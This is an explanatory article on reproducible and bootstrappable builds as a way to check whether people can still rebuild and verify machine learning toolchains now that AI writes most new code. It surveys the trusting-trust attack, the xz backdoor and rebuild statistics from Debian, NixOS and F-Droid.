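# Bootstrappable and reproducible builds as tests of whether people can rebuild an AI-built machine learning toolchain

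## Source, binaries and what a rebuild can test

Reproducible builds and bootstrappable builds are two software engineering practices that help people check where a running program came from. A build turns the text programmers write into a file a computer can run. A build is reproducible if anyone who repeats it gets exactly the same file. It is bootstrappable if the tools that carry it out also come from readable text, down to a starting point small enough to check by hand. Free-software developers developed both practices, mainly as a defence against tampering. The practices now matter for AI too, because AI systems write most of the new code at some AI companies. A rebuild is one way to find out whether people could still make and check that software themselves.

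### A small program, compiled twice

The following program, in the language C, prints a greeting and the date on which somebody built it.

```c
#include <stdio.h>
int main(void) {
    printf("Hello. Built on %s.\n", __DATE__);
    return 0;
}
```

These lines are the program's source, the form that people write, read and change. A processor cannot run them, so a compiler first translates them into machine code, the numeric instructions that the processor carries out. The result is still incomplete, because `printf`, the routine that puts text on the screen, belongs to a library that somebody compiled earlier. A linker connects the program to that library and writes the finished file, the binary. On an ordinary Linux machine, the binary is about 16,000 bytes. A patient expert could decode that many, but nobody could decode a whole web browser. The compiler, the linker, the libraries and the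 utilities around them make up the toolchain.

Most people download software as a binary that someone else compiled. Drexel, Hänggi and Méndez Veiga (2025), in *Reproducible Builds and Insights from an Independent Verifier for Arch Linux*, point out how hard it is to prove that such a file came from the published source. The obvious check is to compile the source again and compare the two files, which programmers usually do with a cryptographic hash. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a number of fixed length, which for SHA-256 is 64 hexadecimal digits. The same file always gives the same hash, changing a single bit gives a hash that looks unrelated, and the designers aim to make it infeasible to construct two different files with the same hash. Two people can therefore check whether their copies of a very large file match by comparing 64 characters.

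If someone compiles the greeting program on Monday and again on Tuesday, the hashes differ because the compiler replaces `__DATE__` with the current date, which changes a few bytes of the binary. *Reproducible Builds* (Lamb and Zacchiroli, 2021) describes a similar problem with `__FILE__`, which inserts the name of the source file. If that name includes the directory, two people who build in their own home folders get different binaries from the same source. If someone removes the date from the greeting program and compiles it twice with the same compiler and options, the hashes match.

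The dated version is harmless, but it makes the check useless, because someone whose own build differs from the downloaded copy cannot tell from the hashes whether the date or tampering caused the difference. Once the date is removed, a mismatch is a reason to investigate.

Hashes can label the inputs of a build too. Courtès (2022) describes how GNU Guix, a software distribution, gives each build result a name containing a hash of all its inputs, including the compiler, libraries and build scripts. If two machines hold different files under the same name, the inputs were the same, so either the build is not reproducible or someone has altered one of the copies.

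### Where the compiler comes from

A matching hash ties the greeting program's binary to its source and to a particular compiler. That compiler is also a binary that had to be built. GCC, the compiler that most Linux distributions use for C, is written in C++, so building it takes a C++ compiler, usually an older GCC. Drexel and colleagues give another example, the Java Development Kit, which is written in Java and requires an existing copy to build. Programmers call such compilers self-hosting.

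Version 10 of the compiler builds version 11, which builds version 12, so the dependency is a chain through time rather than a circle. Courtès recounts that the Linux distribution Debian long handled upgrades informally in this way, compiling each new GCC with the GCC from its previous release. However carefully people read the source of version 12, its binary also depends on version 11's binary, which depends on version 10's, and so on back to files whose origin nobody can now check. A compromise anywhere in the chain can copy itself into later versions without appearing in any source code. The Unix co-creator Ken Thompson described this trusting-trust attack in 1984.

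A seed is a binary that a build uses but did not produce. Guix requires a complete description of how every package is built, including the first GCC, so its developers had to specify their seeds exactly. They originally used a bundle of prebuilt binaries of about 250 MiB. By May 2022 they could start from a program of a few hundred bytes and build everything else from source.

### The layers of a machine learning toolchain

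The greeting program needs a compiler, a linker and a library. A large language model needs many more layers, and a fault or a hidden change in any of them can affect the result. From the bottom up:

- The chip, usually a graphics processor (GPU), does the arithmetic, and its circuits fix what each instruction means.
- Firmware, software that resides on the device itself, starts the chip and manages its power and memory.
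- The driver passes work from the operating system to the GPU.
- Compilers translate source into instructions, one compiler for the main processor and another for GPU kernels, small programs that each perform one operation on the GPU.
- Numerical libraries supply ready-made GPU kernels for common operations such as multiplying matrices, and related libraries move numbers between chips.
- The framework, for example PyTorch, allows researchers to describe a model in a few hundred lines of Python and selects the GPU kernels that will run it.
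- Training code sets out one particular model, feeds it data and adjusts it step by step.
- The weights are the numbers that come out of training, and they determine how the model behaves.

Everything in this list except the weights belongs to the machine learning toolchain, meaning all that people need to train and run a model. The weights are its product. They differ from an ordinary binary because the training code computes them from data, often over weeks, and two runs of the same code may well produce different bits. But once engineers use a trained model to write the next version of the framework or the training code, the weights also become an input, roughly like the old GCC that compiles the new one.

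### Reproducible, bootstrappable, auditable, understood

People who discuss rebuilding tend to confuse four properties. A build is reproducible if the same source, instructions and environment (the tools and libraries at their exact versions) always give bit-for-bit identical output. Lamb and Zacchiroli hold the source, tools and libraries fixed and require the same output regardless of other conditions, such as the system time, directory and username. A build is bootstrappable if, apart from a minimal seed, it depends only on binaries that can themselves be built from source.

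A system is auditable if it is small and clear enough for a competent person to check in full in a realistic time, whether or not anyone has done so. It is understood if people who work with it now can explain how it works and can change or repair it without guessing. Understanding depends on the people as much as on the software, so it can be lost even if the software stays the same.

Each pair of properties can come apart:

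| Has | Lacks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducible | Bootstrappable | The greeting program without its date, compiled with a downloaded GCC. The hash is the same every time, but the compiler goes back to a binary that nobody can rebuild from source. |
| Reproducible | Auditable | Guix's original seed. According to Courtès, Guix could eventually rebuild it and verify the result, yet it remained 250 MiB of opaque binaries. |
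| Reproducible | Understood | A library that an AI agent wrote and no person has read, which gives the same hash on every machine. |
| Bootstrappable | Auditable | A modern GCC that starts from a seed of a few hundred bytes. Every stage comes from source, but the source runs to millions of lines. |
| Bootstrappable | Understood | An old numerical routine whose authors have all retired, compiled with tools that themselves come from source. |
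| Auditable | Understood | A seed of a few hundred bytes, after the only person who had worked through it has left. |

People can also understand a program whose build fails both tests. Any C programmer understands the dated greeting program completely, but its build isn't reproducible, and it isn't bootstrappable either if the compiler was downloaded. GCC's maintainers understand GCC collectively, since each knows some part well, but none of them could check the whole.

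A person can audit the greeting program's source in a minute, but not its compiler, which has at least as much influence on what ends up in the binary. For the same reason, agreement among several builders can mislead. Drexel and colleagues note that if all the builders run the same compromised compiler, they may all produce the same malicious file, and the build will count as perfectly reproducible.

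### How much of the code AI writes

In 2026 several leading AI companies reported what share of their code people no longer write. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* attributes more than 80% of the lines merged into the company's production code, as of May 2026, to its Claude models. The share was in the low single digits before Anthropic released its coding agent in February 2025. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, gave a figure of 75% for the company's new code in April 2026, up from 25% in 2024 and 50% in autumn 2025 (Semafor, *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated*, 2026).

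Such percentages depend on what the company counts. Anthropic's leaders have also spoken of 90% or more, which includes scripts and experimental code. When its chief executive, Dario Amodei, earlier claimed 90% on many teams, Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* estimated that the average across the company was closer to 50% of merged lines. That gap has since narrowed. LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (October 2026), an article on Anthropic's filing for a stock-market listing, reported that Claude now writes 90% of its own code.

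OpenAI measures its coding agents' work in labour time rather than lines of code. According to its *Research acceleration* (2026), by mid-August 2026 agents in its research organisation were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for each day that a person worked. People still set the research priorities and judged the results. OpenAI's *harness engineering* describes a project in which people contributed no code directly at any stage.

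These figures show that AI writes most new code at Anthropic and Google, but they are weaker evidence about the toolchain. A company-wide share includes websites and internal tools, while much of the lower stack, such as drivers and compilers, comes from outside suppliers and open-source projects. The closest to direct evidence is OpenAI's breakdown of what its researchers' agents do, in which research and infrastructure code was the largest category in January 2026 and has grown since. New code is also only part of the code in use, though it may soon be most of it, since the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

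### Regenerating and verifying

If AI writes most of the code, could a rebuild from auditable sources show that people can still regenerate the toolchain and verify it? Regenerating the toolchain and verifying it are different tasks.

Regenerating a toolchain means producing a working one again from stated materials, perhaps because the old copy is lost or no longer trusted. A rebuild test is an attempt to do this, judged against a stated standard of sameness, the strictest being identical bits. How much a pass shows depends heavily on the materials. If they include a ready-made GCC and the chip maker's own driver, the test mostly checks that the instructions are complete. If the rules forbid every binary except a tiny seed, the test is very demanding. Even then, an operator can pass without anyone having read the source, either by typing one command and waiting or by asking an AI agent to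 fix whatever breaks.

Verifying a toolchain means establishing that it does what people want and nothing else. This requires checking both that the binary corresponds to the source and that the source itself is right. A rebuild with matching hashes can establish the first, to the extent that the tools used can be trusted, but it doesn't test the second. Drexel and colleagues say that insecure software stays insecure however reproducibly it builds. They expect reproducible and bootstrappable builds to eradicate compromises of the build process only in combination with independent, exhaustive and periodic audits of the source.

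Exhaustive audits need people to read the code, and code review is already under strain. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) studied 300 million work events at 718 firms, using differences in when the firms adopted AI tools to isolate the tools' effect. After firms adopted coding agents, reviews took longer and drew more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of changes for revision. Anthropic also describes human code review as a new bottleneck. One of its employees described days when everything breaks for reasons they cannot see, adding "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

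Anthropic's remedy is an automated Claude reviewer that reads every proposed change before it can enter the codebase. In a retrospective analysis, the company found that this reviewer would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. The reviewer is useful for catching ordinary mistakes, but it is poor evidence that people can verify the code. It also belongs to the same family as the model that writes the code, so a shared weakness could let a bug past both.

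## The trusting-trust attack

Paul Karger and Roger Schell described the trusting-trust attack in 1974, ten years before Thompson, in a security evaluation of the Multics operating system for the US Air Force. They had planted trap doors, hidden ways past the security controls, by patching Multics binaries, so nobody reading the source code would see them. *Thirty Years Later* (Karger and Schell, 2002) reports that one trap door went out with the manufacturer's regular software to a computer at the Pentagon. It was harmless, but changing a single instruction would have made it dangerous. Nobody found it until about a year after the 1974 report appeared, even though the report hinted at it.

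Recompiling the system from source would remove a patch of that kind, because it replaces the patched binary. The Multics developer Van Vleck recounts in *How the Air Force cracked Multics Security* that the Air Force insisted on receiving all of the Multics source so that it could inspect every line and recompile it. But the 1974 evaluation had already pointed out how a compiler could defeat this remedy. The Multics compiler for the language PL/I was itself written in PL/I, so a trap door in its binary could recognise the compiler's own source, copy itself into each new version, and keep inserting trap doors into the operating system.

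### Thompson's construction

Ken Thompson read about this possibility and built a working version for Unix, which he explained in his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984). He first gives a harmless example of information that stays in a compiler's binary after it is removed from the source.

C programmers write the vertical tab, a control character, as `\v`. A C compiler has to translate those two symbols into the character's number, 11. If the compiler is itself written in C, the neatest way to write this rule is circular: on reading `\v`, produce `\v`. The existing compiler rejects that line because it has no number for `\v` yet. So the programmer first writes 11 in the rule, compiles the source, and installs the new binary. That binary can compile the circular rule, which then replaces the 11. The number no longer appears in the source, but each compiler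 binary puts it into the next one it compiles.

Thompson passed on a back door by the same route:

1. He added lines to the compiler's source that check whether the compiler is working on `login`, the program that asks Unix users for their passwords. If it is, the compiler adds code that also accepts a password Thompson knows. Anyone reading the compiler's source would notice these lines.
2. He added a second check, this time for the compiler's own source. If it matches, the compiler inserts both checks into the new compiler. The inserted code has to include a complete copy of itself, which Thompson achieved with a known trick for writing programs that print their own source.
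3. He compiled the altered source with the clean compiler and installed the result as the official compiler.
4. He deleted both additions, which returned the source to its original state.
5. Whenever anyone compiled that clean source, the installed binary put both checks back. Compiling `login` from clean source gave a `login` with the back door.

Nearly forty years later, the programmer Russ Cox asked Thompson for the code and ran it on an emulator of 1970s Unix. In *Running the "Reflections on Trusting Trust" Compiler*, Cox (2023) was surprised by how small the code was, at 99 lines of C and a 20-line script. From the same clean source, the clean compiler produced a 10,724-byte compiler and the compromised one produced a 12,918-byte compiler.

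Thompson let one group at Bell Labs take a copy of the compiler, and accounts differ on what happened next. Wheeler (2009) writes in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* that nobody ever detected the attack. Cox compared several accounts and concludes that a bug made the compiler grow each time it compiled itself, and that the group noticed the growth and eventually stopped the back door from reproducing itself. Thompson said in 2023 that the group stopped it without finding out what it was. Nobody found the back door by reading source code in any of these accounts.

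### The argument, premise by premise

Thompson concluded that no amount of checking source protects people from untrusted code. The argument runs as follows:

1. Source review examines text.
2. A binary's behaviour depends on that text and also on the tool that translated it.
3. That tool is a binary too, and an earlier tool produced it, so reviewing its source leaves the same doubt.
4. Source review alone therefore never reaches a point where the doubt ends.

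Wheeler finds it impractical for reviewers to read a modern compiler's binary as well as its source, because modern compilers are too large and change too often. A program that compared source and binary automatically would have to be about as complex as a compiler, and people would then have to trust that program. An attacker can also tamper with the tools used to inspect the binary. According to Wheeler, Thompson did this in his demonstration by altering the disassembler, the program that turns machine code into something readable, so that it hid the attack.

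The `\v` example shows that binaries depend on the tool that made them. This is harmless in most compilers, but testing would rarely expose the exceptions, because the attacker chooses when the malicious code acts. A `login` program with a secret password behaves normally for everyone who doesn't type it. The developers of GCC and many other compilers also have the compiler compile itself repeatedly and check that successive generations match, but Wheeler points out that a compromised compiler can pass this check. In Cox's run, for example, the compromised compiler reproduced itself bit for bit from clean source after one extra round to remove a difference in file names.

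The weakest step is the claim that every tool inherits the doubt. It holds for any self-hosting compiler, and an interpreted language has the same problem because its interpreter is also a binary. But the chain of tools is finite. It began with people entering machine code by hand, and a build can start there again, from a seed small enough for a person to check without relying on an earlier compiler. A second, independent compiler can also provide evidence about the first, as in diverse double-compiling. Both methods add something to source review, so the conclusion holds only for source review alone.

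Thompson's construction doesn't establish his own, stronger moral that "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." It does support his remark that an attacker could use an assembler, a loader or processor microcode in the same way, and that the attack gets harder to detect at each lower level. Somebody who has checked a seed byte by byte probably hasn't checked the processor it runs on.

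### A compromise carried by `strip`

Most later work on the attack has focused on compilers. Malka, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting-Trust Attack against an Entire Linux Distribution through Binary Manipulation*, instead built one around `strip`, a small utility that removes symbols and other unneeded information from finished binaries without reading or generating source code.

Researchers demonstrated the attack on NixOS, a Linux distribution that builds its toolchain from a seed of about twenty prebuilt programs. They replaced the seed's copy of `strip` with a tampered one and left all source files and build instructions unchanged. During the bootstrap, NixOS builds new copies of `strip` from source, and a routine clean-up step runs the existing copy on each new one. The tampered copy used that step to add its payload to its successor, which did the same to the next. The payload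 reached the `strip` in the final toolchain, which NixOS uses to build everything else, even though nothing in that toolchain refers to the original seed when it runs.

Malka and colleagues used this toolchain to build a complete graphical installer containing 1,199 packages. The payload only made each program print a line of text, so the infected programs were easy to count. Of the 3,791 programs that could run from the command line, 3,790 printed the line, whatever language they were written in. The exception was Firefox, whose build instructions skip `strip`. Every package built successfully, and all the functional tests passed, including installing NixOS from scratch on a virtual machine.

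A tool can carry a compromise in this way if it meets three conditions:

- The build relies on a ready-made copy of the tool before it builds the tool from source.
- An earlier copy of the tool modifies the newly built copy.
- The modified copy goes on to do the same job in later builds.

Malka and colleagues checked nearly forty utilities in the NixOS bootstrap against these conditions. Besides `strip`, one other utility clearly met all three, and two that copy files into place might, depending on how a package installs itself. Utilities that unpack archives or edit source text didn't meet the conditions because they don't normally touch finished programs. An auditor therefore has to examine other tools as well as the compiler, though some warrant less suspicion than others.

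If a second team checks the installer by rebuilding it from the same source, instructions and seed, their `strip` inserts the same bytes in the same places as the first team's, so every hash matches. The same would happen if both teams shared a compromised compiler. Replacing only the compiler wouldn't expose the payload, because the same `strip` would process the output of both compilers. The second team needs a `strip` with a different origin. A rebuild test of a machine learning toolchain would therefore have to vary the build utilities as well as the compiler.

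The experiment assumes that the attacker can replace a program in the seed, for instance by breaking into the machine that publishes it or by persuading maintainers to accept a new one. Malka and colleagues didn't test how hard that would be. They caution that other distributions bootstrap differently and may not run `strip` by default.

### Fragility and the known cases

A common objection is that such an attack would soon break by itself, but Wheeler thinks defenders shouldn't count on this "fragility", as he calls it. Thompson's code found its targets by looking for exact lines of source, so a programmer who rewrote one of those lines for an unrelated reason could have unknowingly broken the attack. Wheeler argues that an attacker can plant several triggers, so that one still works when another fails, and that programmers may mistake a malfunction for an ordinary compiler bug and work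 around it. His argument is plausible, although the compiler that Thompson released at Bell Labs did break by accident.

Malka and colleagues reply more directly that their attack never reads source code, so rewriting the source of `strip` doesn't disturb it. The attack depends on the build procedure and the format of binaries. Firefox wasn't infected because its build instructions left out one step, and if the instructions for `strip` left out that step, the infection would presumably stop there. The experiment covered only one bootstrap of one version of NixOS, so it doesn't show how well the payload would survive years of updates. Malka and colleagues note that an attacker could make the payload less conspicuous by having it infect only new copies of `strip` until it encountered the intended target.

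This attack has happened outside a laboratory, although the other common objection is that hardly anyone has done it. The clearest case is Induc, a virus that infected Delphi, a programming environment for Windows. According to *A short history of Induc*, from the antivirus company Kaspersky's Securelist site, the virus altered a compiled library file so that every Delphi program then built on the machine contained the virus. When run on another computer, those programs also infected any suitable version of Delphi there. The virus deleted the source it had altered, so developers who read their own code saw nothing wrong. The security company F-Secure found that infected programs also tried to reinfect Delphi if the virus's backup file was missing.

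Induc circulated for about a year before a Russian programmer, Aleksandr Alekseev, identified it in August 2009. By then it had infected a popular media player, a messaging program and several Trojans for stealing bank details. The Trojans' writers had evidently compiled them with an infected copy of Delphi. Some security companies' lists of safe files included infected programs.

Wheeler describes Induc as modifying the compiler itself, but *Win32/Induc.C* (Lipovský, 2011) shows that it changed a standard library, not the compiler program. Induc still closely resembles the trusting-trust attack, because it propagated itself and survived recompilation from clean source. However, it spread when people ran infected programs, whereas Thompson's back door spread when the compiler compiled its successor.

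XcodeGhost reached far more people but did not propagate itself. In 2015 somebody added malicious files to installers for Xcode, Apple's tool for building iPhone apps, and shared the installers on a Chinese file service. Palo Alto Networks' *Novel Malware XcodeGhost Modifies Xcode, Infects Apple iOS Apps* explains that the tampered Xcode added code to each app, which then sent information about the phone to the attackers. According to internal Apple emails from a later court case, reported in Vice's *The Fortnite Trial Is Exposing Details About the Biggest iPhone Hack*, 128 million people had downloaded affected apps, of which there were more than 2,500. But Palo Alto Networks' analysis describes no way for an infected app to tamper with another copy of Xcode. A developer could remove the malicious code by installing Xcode from Apple and recompiling.

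Researchers have easily repeated Thompson's attack on modern tools. Cox did it with the Go compiler, as did Skrimstad in a University of Oslo thesis, so technical difficulty doesn't explain well why so few real cases are known. Some may have gone unnoticed, as Induc did for a year, largely because it did nothing that antivirus software looked for. Cox's simpler explanation is that attackers have easier options. Almost nobody checks whether the binaries they download match the published source, and programmers routinely run code that strangers have put online. The attackers behind the 2024 xz backdoor, for example, hid their code in files that accompanied a compression library.

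Securelist made the same point in 2009, when it doubted criminals would adopt Induc's method. Two years later Lipovský found a version of Induc that downloaded a password stealer. That version also spread in an ordinary way, by infecting programs on USB sticks, which suggests that spreading through Delphi alone was too slow. If defenders block easier attacks, for instance by routinely comparing binaries with independent rebuilds, a compromise that the comparison can't detect becomes more attractive to attackers.

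## Reproducible builds

Comparing a download with an independent rebuild works only if honest builders all get the same file. Levsen's (2026) talk about checking Debian, *reproduce.debian.net*, gives the current definition of a reproducible build from the Reproducible Builds project, which coordinates this work across many distributions. Under this definition, the software's authors or distributors decide which features of the build environment must be the same and which output files must match.

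That gives them some freedom. If a distributor counted the system date as part of the environment, even the dated greeting program would be reproducible, because anyone could set their clock to the right day. Lamb and Zacchiroli's stricter definition rules this out, since the date may vary. In practice, builders fix the exact versions of the source and every tool and library, along with the commands and compiler options. They also fix the type of processor, because a program compiled for an Intel chip can't match one compiled for an ARM chip. Build logs may differ, since Drexel and colleagues don't count them as output.

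### Why honest builds differ

The output sometimes includes details of the builder's machine, such as the time or the username. The build can also behave randomly, for example because parallel tasks finish in a different order each time. When people train a model, a different order can also change how sums are rounded.

Early projects such as Bitcoin and the Tor Browser dealt with leaks by building inside a sealed environment that looks the same on every machine. This slows builds down, restricts developers' choice of tools and leaves most random behaviour in place, so Lamb and Zacchiroli prefer to repair the tools and build scripts themselves. The common causes have well-known remedies:

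| What varies | How it gets into the output | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Date and time | `__DATE__` in C, dates on generated manual pages, file times inside `.zip` and `.tar` archives | Leave the date out, or take it from the `SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH` setting |
| File order | Linux can list a directory's files in any order, so the linker may receive them in a different sequence | Sort the list first |
| Build path | `__FILE__` and debugging information can include the full directory name | Compiler options such as `-ffile-prefix-map`, which shorten the path |
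| Locale (language and regional settings) | Sorting rules, date formats and messages depend on the language | Set one fixed locale, usually the plain `C` locale, for the whole build |
| Random values | Hash tables that return their entries in arbitrary order, randomly generated identifiers | Sort the entries, or start the random number generator from a fixed value |
| Leftover memory | Unused gaps in a file contain whatever was in memory at the time | Fill the gaps with zeros |

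`SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH` holds a date from the source, usually that of its latest changelog entry. GCC uses this date for `__DATE__`, so two people who build the greeting program with the same setting get the same hash, even on different days.

Some filesystems vary file order more than others, so a build can match every time on its developer's laptop and differ elsewhere. The Reproducible Builds project wrote disorderfs, a filesystem that can deliberately reverse the order of files, to expose such faults during testing.

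By November 2023, Debian's developers had documented 422 causes of differing build output. In Drexel and colleagues' summary, 30% involve timestamps, 17% randomness and 16% paths. These are percentages of known causes, some of which affect far more packages than others. Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann (2025), in *Does Functional Package Management Enable Reproducible Builds at Scale?*, counted affected packages instead. They searched about 86,000 failed comparisons from NixOS for text that points to a known cause, and found build dates in 14.8%. Dates, build identifiers, environment variables and operating-system details together explained 19.7%. They didn't search for file order or random values, so many of the remaining failures may have equally ordinary causes, but someone would have to inspect them to find out.

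### Independent rebuilders

To repeat a build, the second builder needs to know what the first one used. Debian's build machines record this in a `.buildinfo` file, which lists the source version, the exact version of every dependency and the hash of each output file. The program rebuilderd reads the file, recreates the environment with the recorded versions, builds the package and compares the result with the copy that Debian distributes. The old versions come from Debian's archive of every package since 2005. Drexel and colleagues point out that smaller projects can't afford such an archive.

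Running a rebuilder is cheaper. Drexel and colleagues set one up for Arch Linux with a small cloud server and a refurbished PC. The rebuilder checks for new packages every five minutes, rebuilds them, publishes the results and keeps retrying the ones that fail. The failures led them to a previously unnoticed packaging mistake in 16 packages related to Certbot, a tool that installs security certificates on websites.

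By May 2026, Arch Linux had about five rebuilders, Debian had five or six and Fedora had one. Levsen appealed for more, asking the audience "do you really want to put all your trust in me???" Lamb and Zacchiroli suggest that when rebuilders disagree, users could accept the hash that more than half of them report. An attacker would then have to compromise at least half of the rebuilders.

The Reproducible Builds project's June 2026 report describes repro-threshold, a program that Debian users can now try. It checks for signed confirmations from several rebuilders before it allows a package to be installed. Each of the package's dependencies needs confirmation too, so a single unreproducible library can block many programs. On one system in Levsen's slides, 60 of 2,268 installed packages were not reproducible.

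Multiple confirmations of a build mean little if the same people produced them all. Nanni, Malka and colleagues (2026) explain in *Understanding Build Reproducibility in the F-Droid Ecosystem* that F-Droid, a store for open-source Android apps, compares its own build of some apps with the developer's, so two separate parties have to agree. For the other apps, a verification server rebuilds the app after publication, but F-Droid also runs that server. Someone who had compromised F-Droid's infrastructure might be able to alter both builds.

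The Reproducible Builds project developed diffoscope to find out why two builds differ. A package may hold a compressed archive that holds a compiled program, so diffoscope unpacks both files layer by layer, translates the contents into readable text, and displays the lines that differ. When Nanni and colleagues rebuilt the note-taking app Joplin, for example, diffoscope showed extra code in one copy, probably because the two builds had used different versions of a library for `.zip` files. A person still has to work out what caused a difference and whether it is harmless.

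### Debian's rule and the current rates

On 9 May 2026 Debian began to enforce reproducibility. Gevers (2026) announced in *bits from the release team* that the software that moves packages into Debian's testing branch now blocks new packages that a rebuild can't reproduce. It also blocks updates that would make a reproducible package already in testing unreproducible. The testing branch will become the next stable release, Debian 14 (forky).

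The rule lets packages that were already unreproducible stay in testing for now, and maintainers can ask for exceptions. Levsen nevertheless calls full reproducibility "a political decision and nothing technical", since Debian could refuse any package that fails to reproduce. Drexel and colleagues had warned that refusing unreproducible software would be controversial and might split the distribution.

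Debian has two success rates because it runs two different tests. The test behind the new rule uses the `.buildinfo` files to repeat the original build as closely as possible. In May 2026, it reproduced 23,371 of 23,785 architecture-independent packages in forky (98.3%), according to *Reproductibilité obligatoire, tests de paquets binaires et nouvelle architecture* (Sibaud, 2026). These packages contain files such as scripts and documentation, which are the same on every processor. For packages compiled for 64-bit Intel and AMD processors, Levsen gives a rate of 97.2%, with failures in 512 source packages.

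The other test builds each package twice in environments that differ in more than 30 ways, such as a clock that is 18 months ahead in the second build. A status page from Reproducible Builds gives the mid-2026 results for forky on the same Intel and AMD processors. Of 38,239 source packages, 36,485 (95.4%) gave identical output, 1,256 gave differing output and 353 failed to build. The rest timed out or never reached the build. Among packages that built successfully, the rate of identical output was 96.7%.

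Gevers (2026), in a follow-up message to the announcement, acknowledges that some people call the first test "easy", but says it covers what matters to users, which is whether others can reproduce the binaries they actually run. He also admits that its diffoscope reports can be unhelpful. Some show only that a build identifier differs, because the build has already removed the debugging information that contained the real difference.

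The test with varied conditions is more informative for people who may have to rebuild a toolchain without its original environment, because it reveals accidental dependence on the builder's machine that an exact copy of the environment would hide. Setting the clock forward also reveals some builds that will fail in the future, such as those that contain a security certificate with an expiry date.

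### Other software collections

NixOS, the distribution that the `strip` attack compromised, draws on a package collection even larger than Debian's. In a 2025 study, Malka and colleagues rebuilt packages from 17 snapshots of it taken between 2017 and 2023, and compared the results with the binaries NixOS had stored. Across 709,816 builds, the share of identical results ranged from 69% to 91% and mostly rose over time. They later reported rates of up to 93% for 2024.

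The exception was June 2020, when a change in pip, the program that installs Python packages, made most Python packages in the collection unreproducible. Only 6% of them were reproducible then, but the figure had recovered to 98% by April 2023.

Most repairs seem to have been accidental too. Malka and colleagues examined 100 randomly chosen changes that made a package reproducible, and found no mention of reproducibility in 93 of them. Many were routine version updates. By contrast, volunteers monitor the packages in NixOS's minimal installation image for reproducibility, and more than 95% of these were reproducible from May 2019 onwards, even during the 2020 drop. Monitoring is a plausible explanation, but these are also core packages that maintainers probably look after more carefully.

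Reproducibility rates are much lower where nobody curates the collection. The Reproducible Builds project's February 2026 report summarises a study by Oreofe Solarin of 2,000 GitHub repositories with instructions for building a Docker container, a package that bundles a program with everything it needs to run. The study found that 56% of the repositories produced a working build, and 2.7% of those builds were reproducible without changes to the build settings. Changing the settings raised that share to about 21%.

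Much machine learning software comes from the Python Package Index, which has no defined way of making reproducible builds (Cannon 2026, *What's missing to have reproducible builds on PyPI*). Fewer than a fifth of the Python rebuilds that Jens Dietrich and colleagues examined matched the published package byte for byte, according to the Reproducible Builds project's July 2026 report. The high rates for Debian and NixOS are therefore weak evidence about a typical machine learning toolchain.

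### Losing the ability to rebuild

A package that can be reproduced bit for bit today may not even build in five years. Nanni and colleagues tried to rebuild 18,904 app versions, dating from September 2018 to February 2026, that F-Droid had once confirmed as reproducible. They rebuilt 15,831 of them, or 83.7%. Of those, 94% still matched the original bit for bit, so about 79% of all the versions both built and matched.

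Missing dependencies caused 76% of the build failures, because a required library or other component was no longer available from its original host. In another 10% of failures, the app's own source had disappeared. Older versions failed more often, and only half of those from about five years earlier could still be tested.

F-Droid doesn't systematically record the environment in which it builds an app, so the researchers inferred the right Debian version from the publication date. They then recreated build machines for four Debian releases, worked around expired certificates and ran old versions of F-Droid's software. Most people wouldn't do this much work, and someone who followed the published instructions on a current machine would probably have rebuilt fewer apps.

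An app's build could fail because someone else stopped hosting a file, even if nobody had changed the app's source or introduced random behaviour. A successful rebuild is therefore evidence only that the build worked on that date, and people who want to know whether they can still rebuild a toolchain need to try again from time to time. They should also distinguish a build that completes but gives different bits, which leaves them with working software and something to investigate, from one that fails because a library has vanished, which may leave them with nothing to run.

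Better archives can prevent much of this loss. In the NixOS study, more than 99% of packages still built, including those from 2017, but Malka and colleagues took the tools, libraries and source from NixOS's own store of past builds. They didn't test whether these were still available from the original websites. The F-Droid builds had to rely on outside hosts. Nanni and colleagues recommend archiving the source of each app and all its dependencies in a long-term repository such as Software Heritage, and recording the exact build environment.

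Archives don't protect against later changes to the software. In the 1990s the company Cygnus made GCC and several related tools reproducible for its customers. Drexel and colleagues recount that later developers, who weren't aiming for reproducibility, reintroduced some of the old problems, which others then had to fix again.

### What a match proves

If an independent rebuild matches a downloaded binary, then the stated source, tools and environment do produce that binary. A match rules out tampering after the build or on only one of the build machines. In 2020, for example, attackers inserted malicious code into a SolarWinds product while the company was building it. A rebuild on a clean machine would have produced a different file, but outsiders couldn't have attempted one because the source was private.

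Two builders' outputs can match even if both used the same compromised tool, such as the tampered `strip`. According to the Reproducible Builds project's June report, Kenichiro Muto and Kuniyasu Suzaki propose recording which files a build opens to address part of this problem. Outsiders could then check that the build used the intended tools and inputs, but they would still have to decide whether to trust those tools.

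Matching builds also do not show that the source is harmless, or even that it is the source people have reviewed. An attacker exploited this gap in 2024.

### The xz backdoor

Someone using the name Jia Tan spent more than two years becoming a trusted maintainer of xz, a compression library that most Linux distributions include, and then added a backdoor to versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1. On some systems, the remote login server loads this library, so anyone with the attacker's secret key could have run commands on those machines without logging in.

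Jia Tan hid the malicious code, already compiled, in the project's public repository inside files that looked like test data. Compression software needs damaged and unusual files for testing, so nobody would expect to be able to read them. The code did nothing until a script extracted it and linked it into the library. The lines that started this process were not in the repository, only in the tarballs, the source archives published for each release, which distributions normally build from. The lines took effect only during a Debian or RPM package build on 64-bit x86 Linux. RPM is the package format used by Fedora and several other distributions.

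Some comparisons would have exposed the backdoor and others would not:

| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| Debian's binary and a rebuild from the same tarball | A match, because both builds insert the backdoor |
| Two Debian package builds with different clocks, paths and usernames | A match, because none of these conditions affects the script |
| The tarball and the repository | A difference in the build files, which someone would have to recognise as malicious |
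| A package built from the tarball and one built from the repository | A difference, because only the tarball build contains the backdoor |
| A Debian package build and an ordinary build of the same tarball | A difference, because the script stays inactive in the ordinary build |

Comparing the tarball with the repository would have been the most direct check, but this is hard because release archives for projects like xz normally contain generated build files that the repository lacks. The altered file looked like one of these, so a reviewer would have had to compare the altered file with its standard version from another project.

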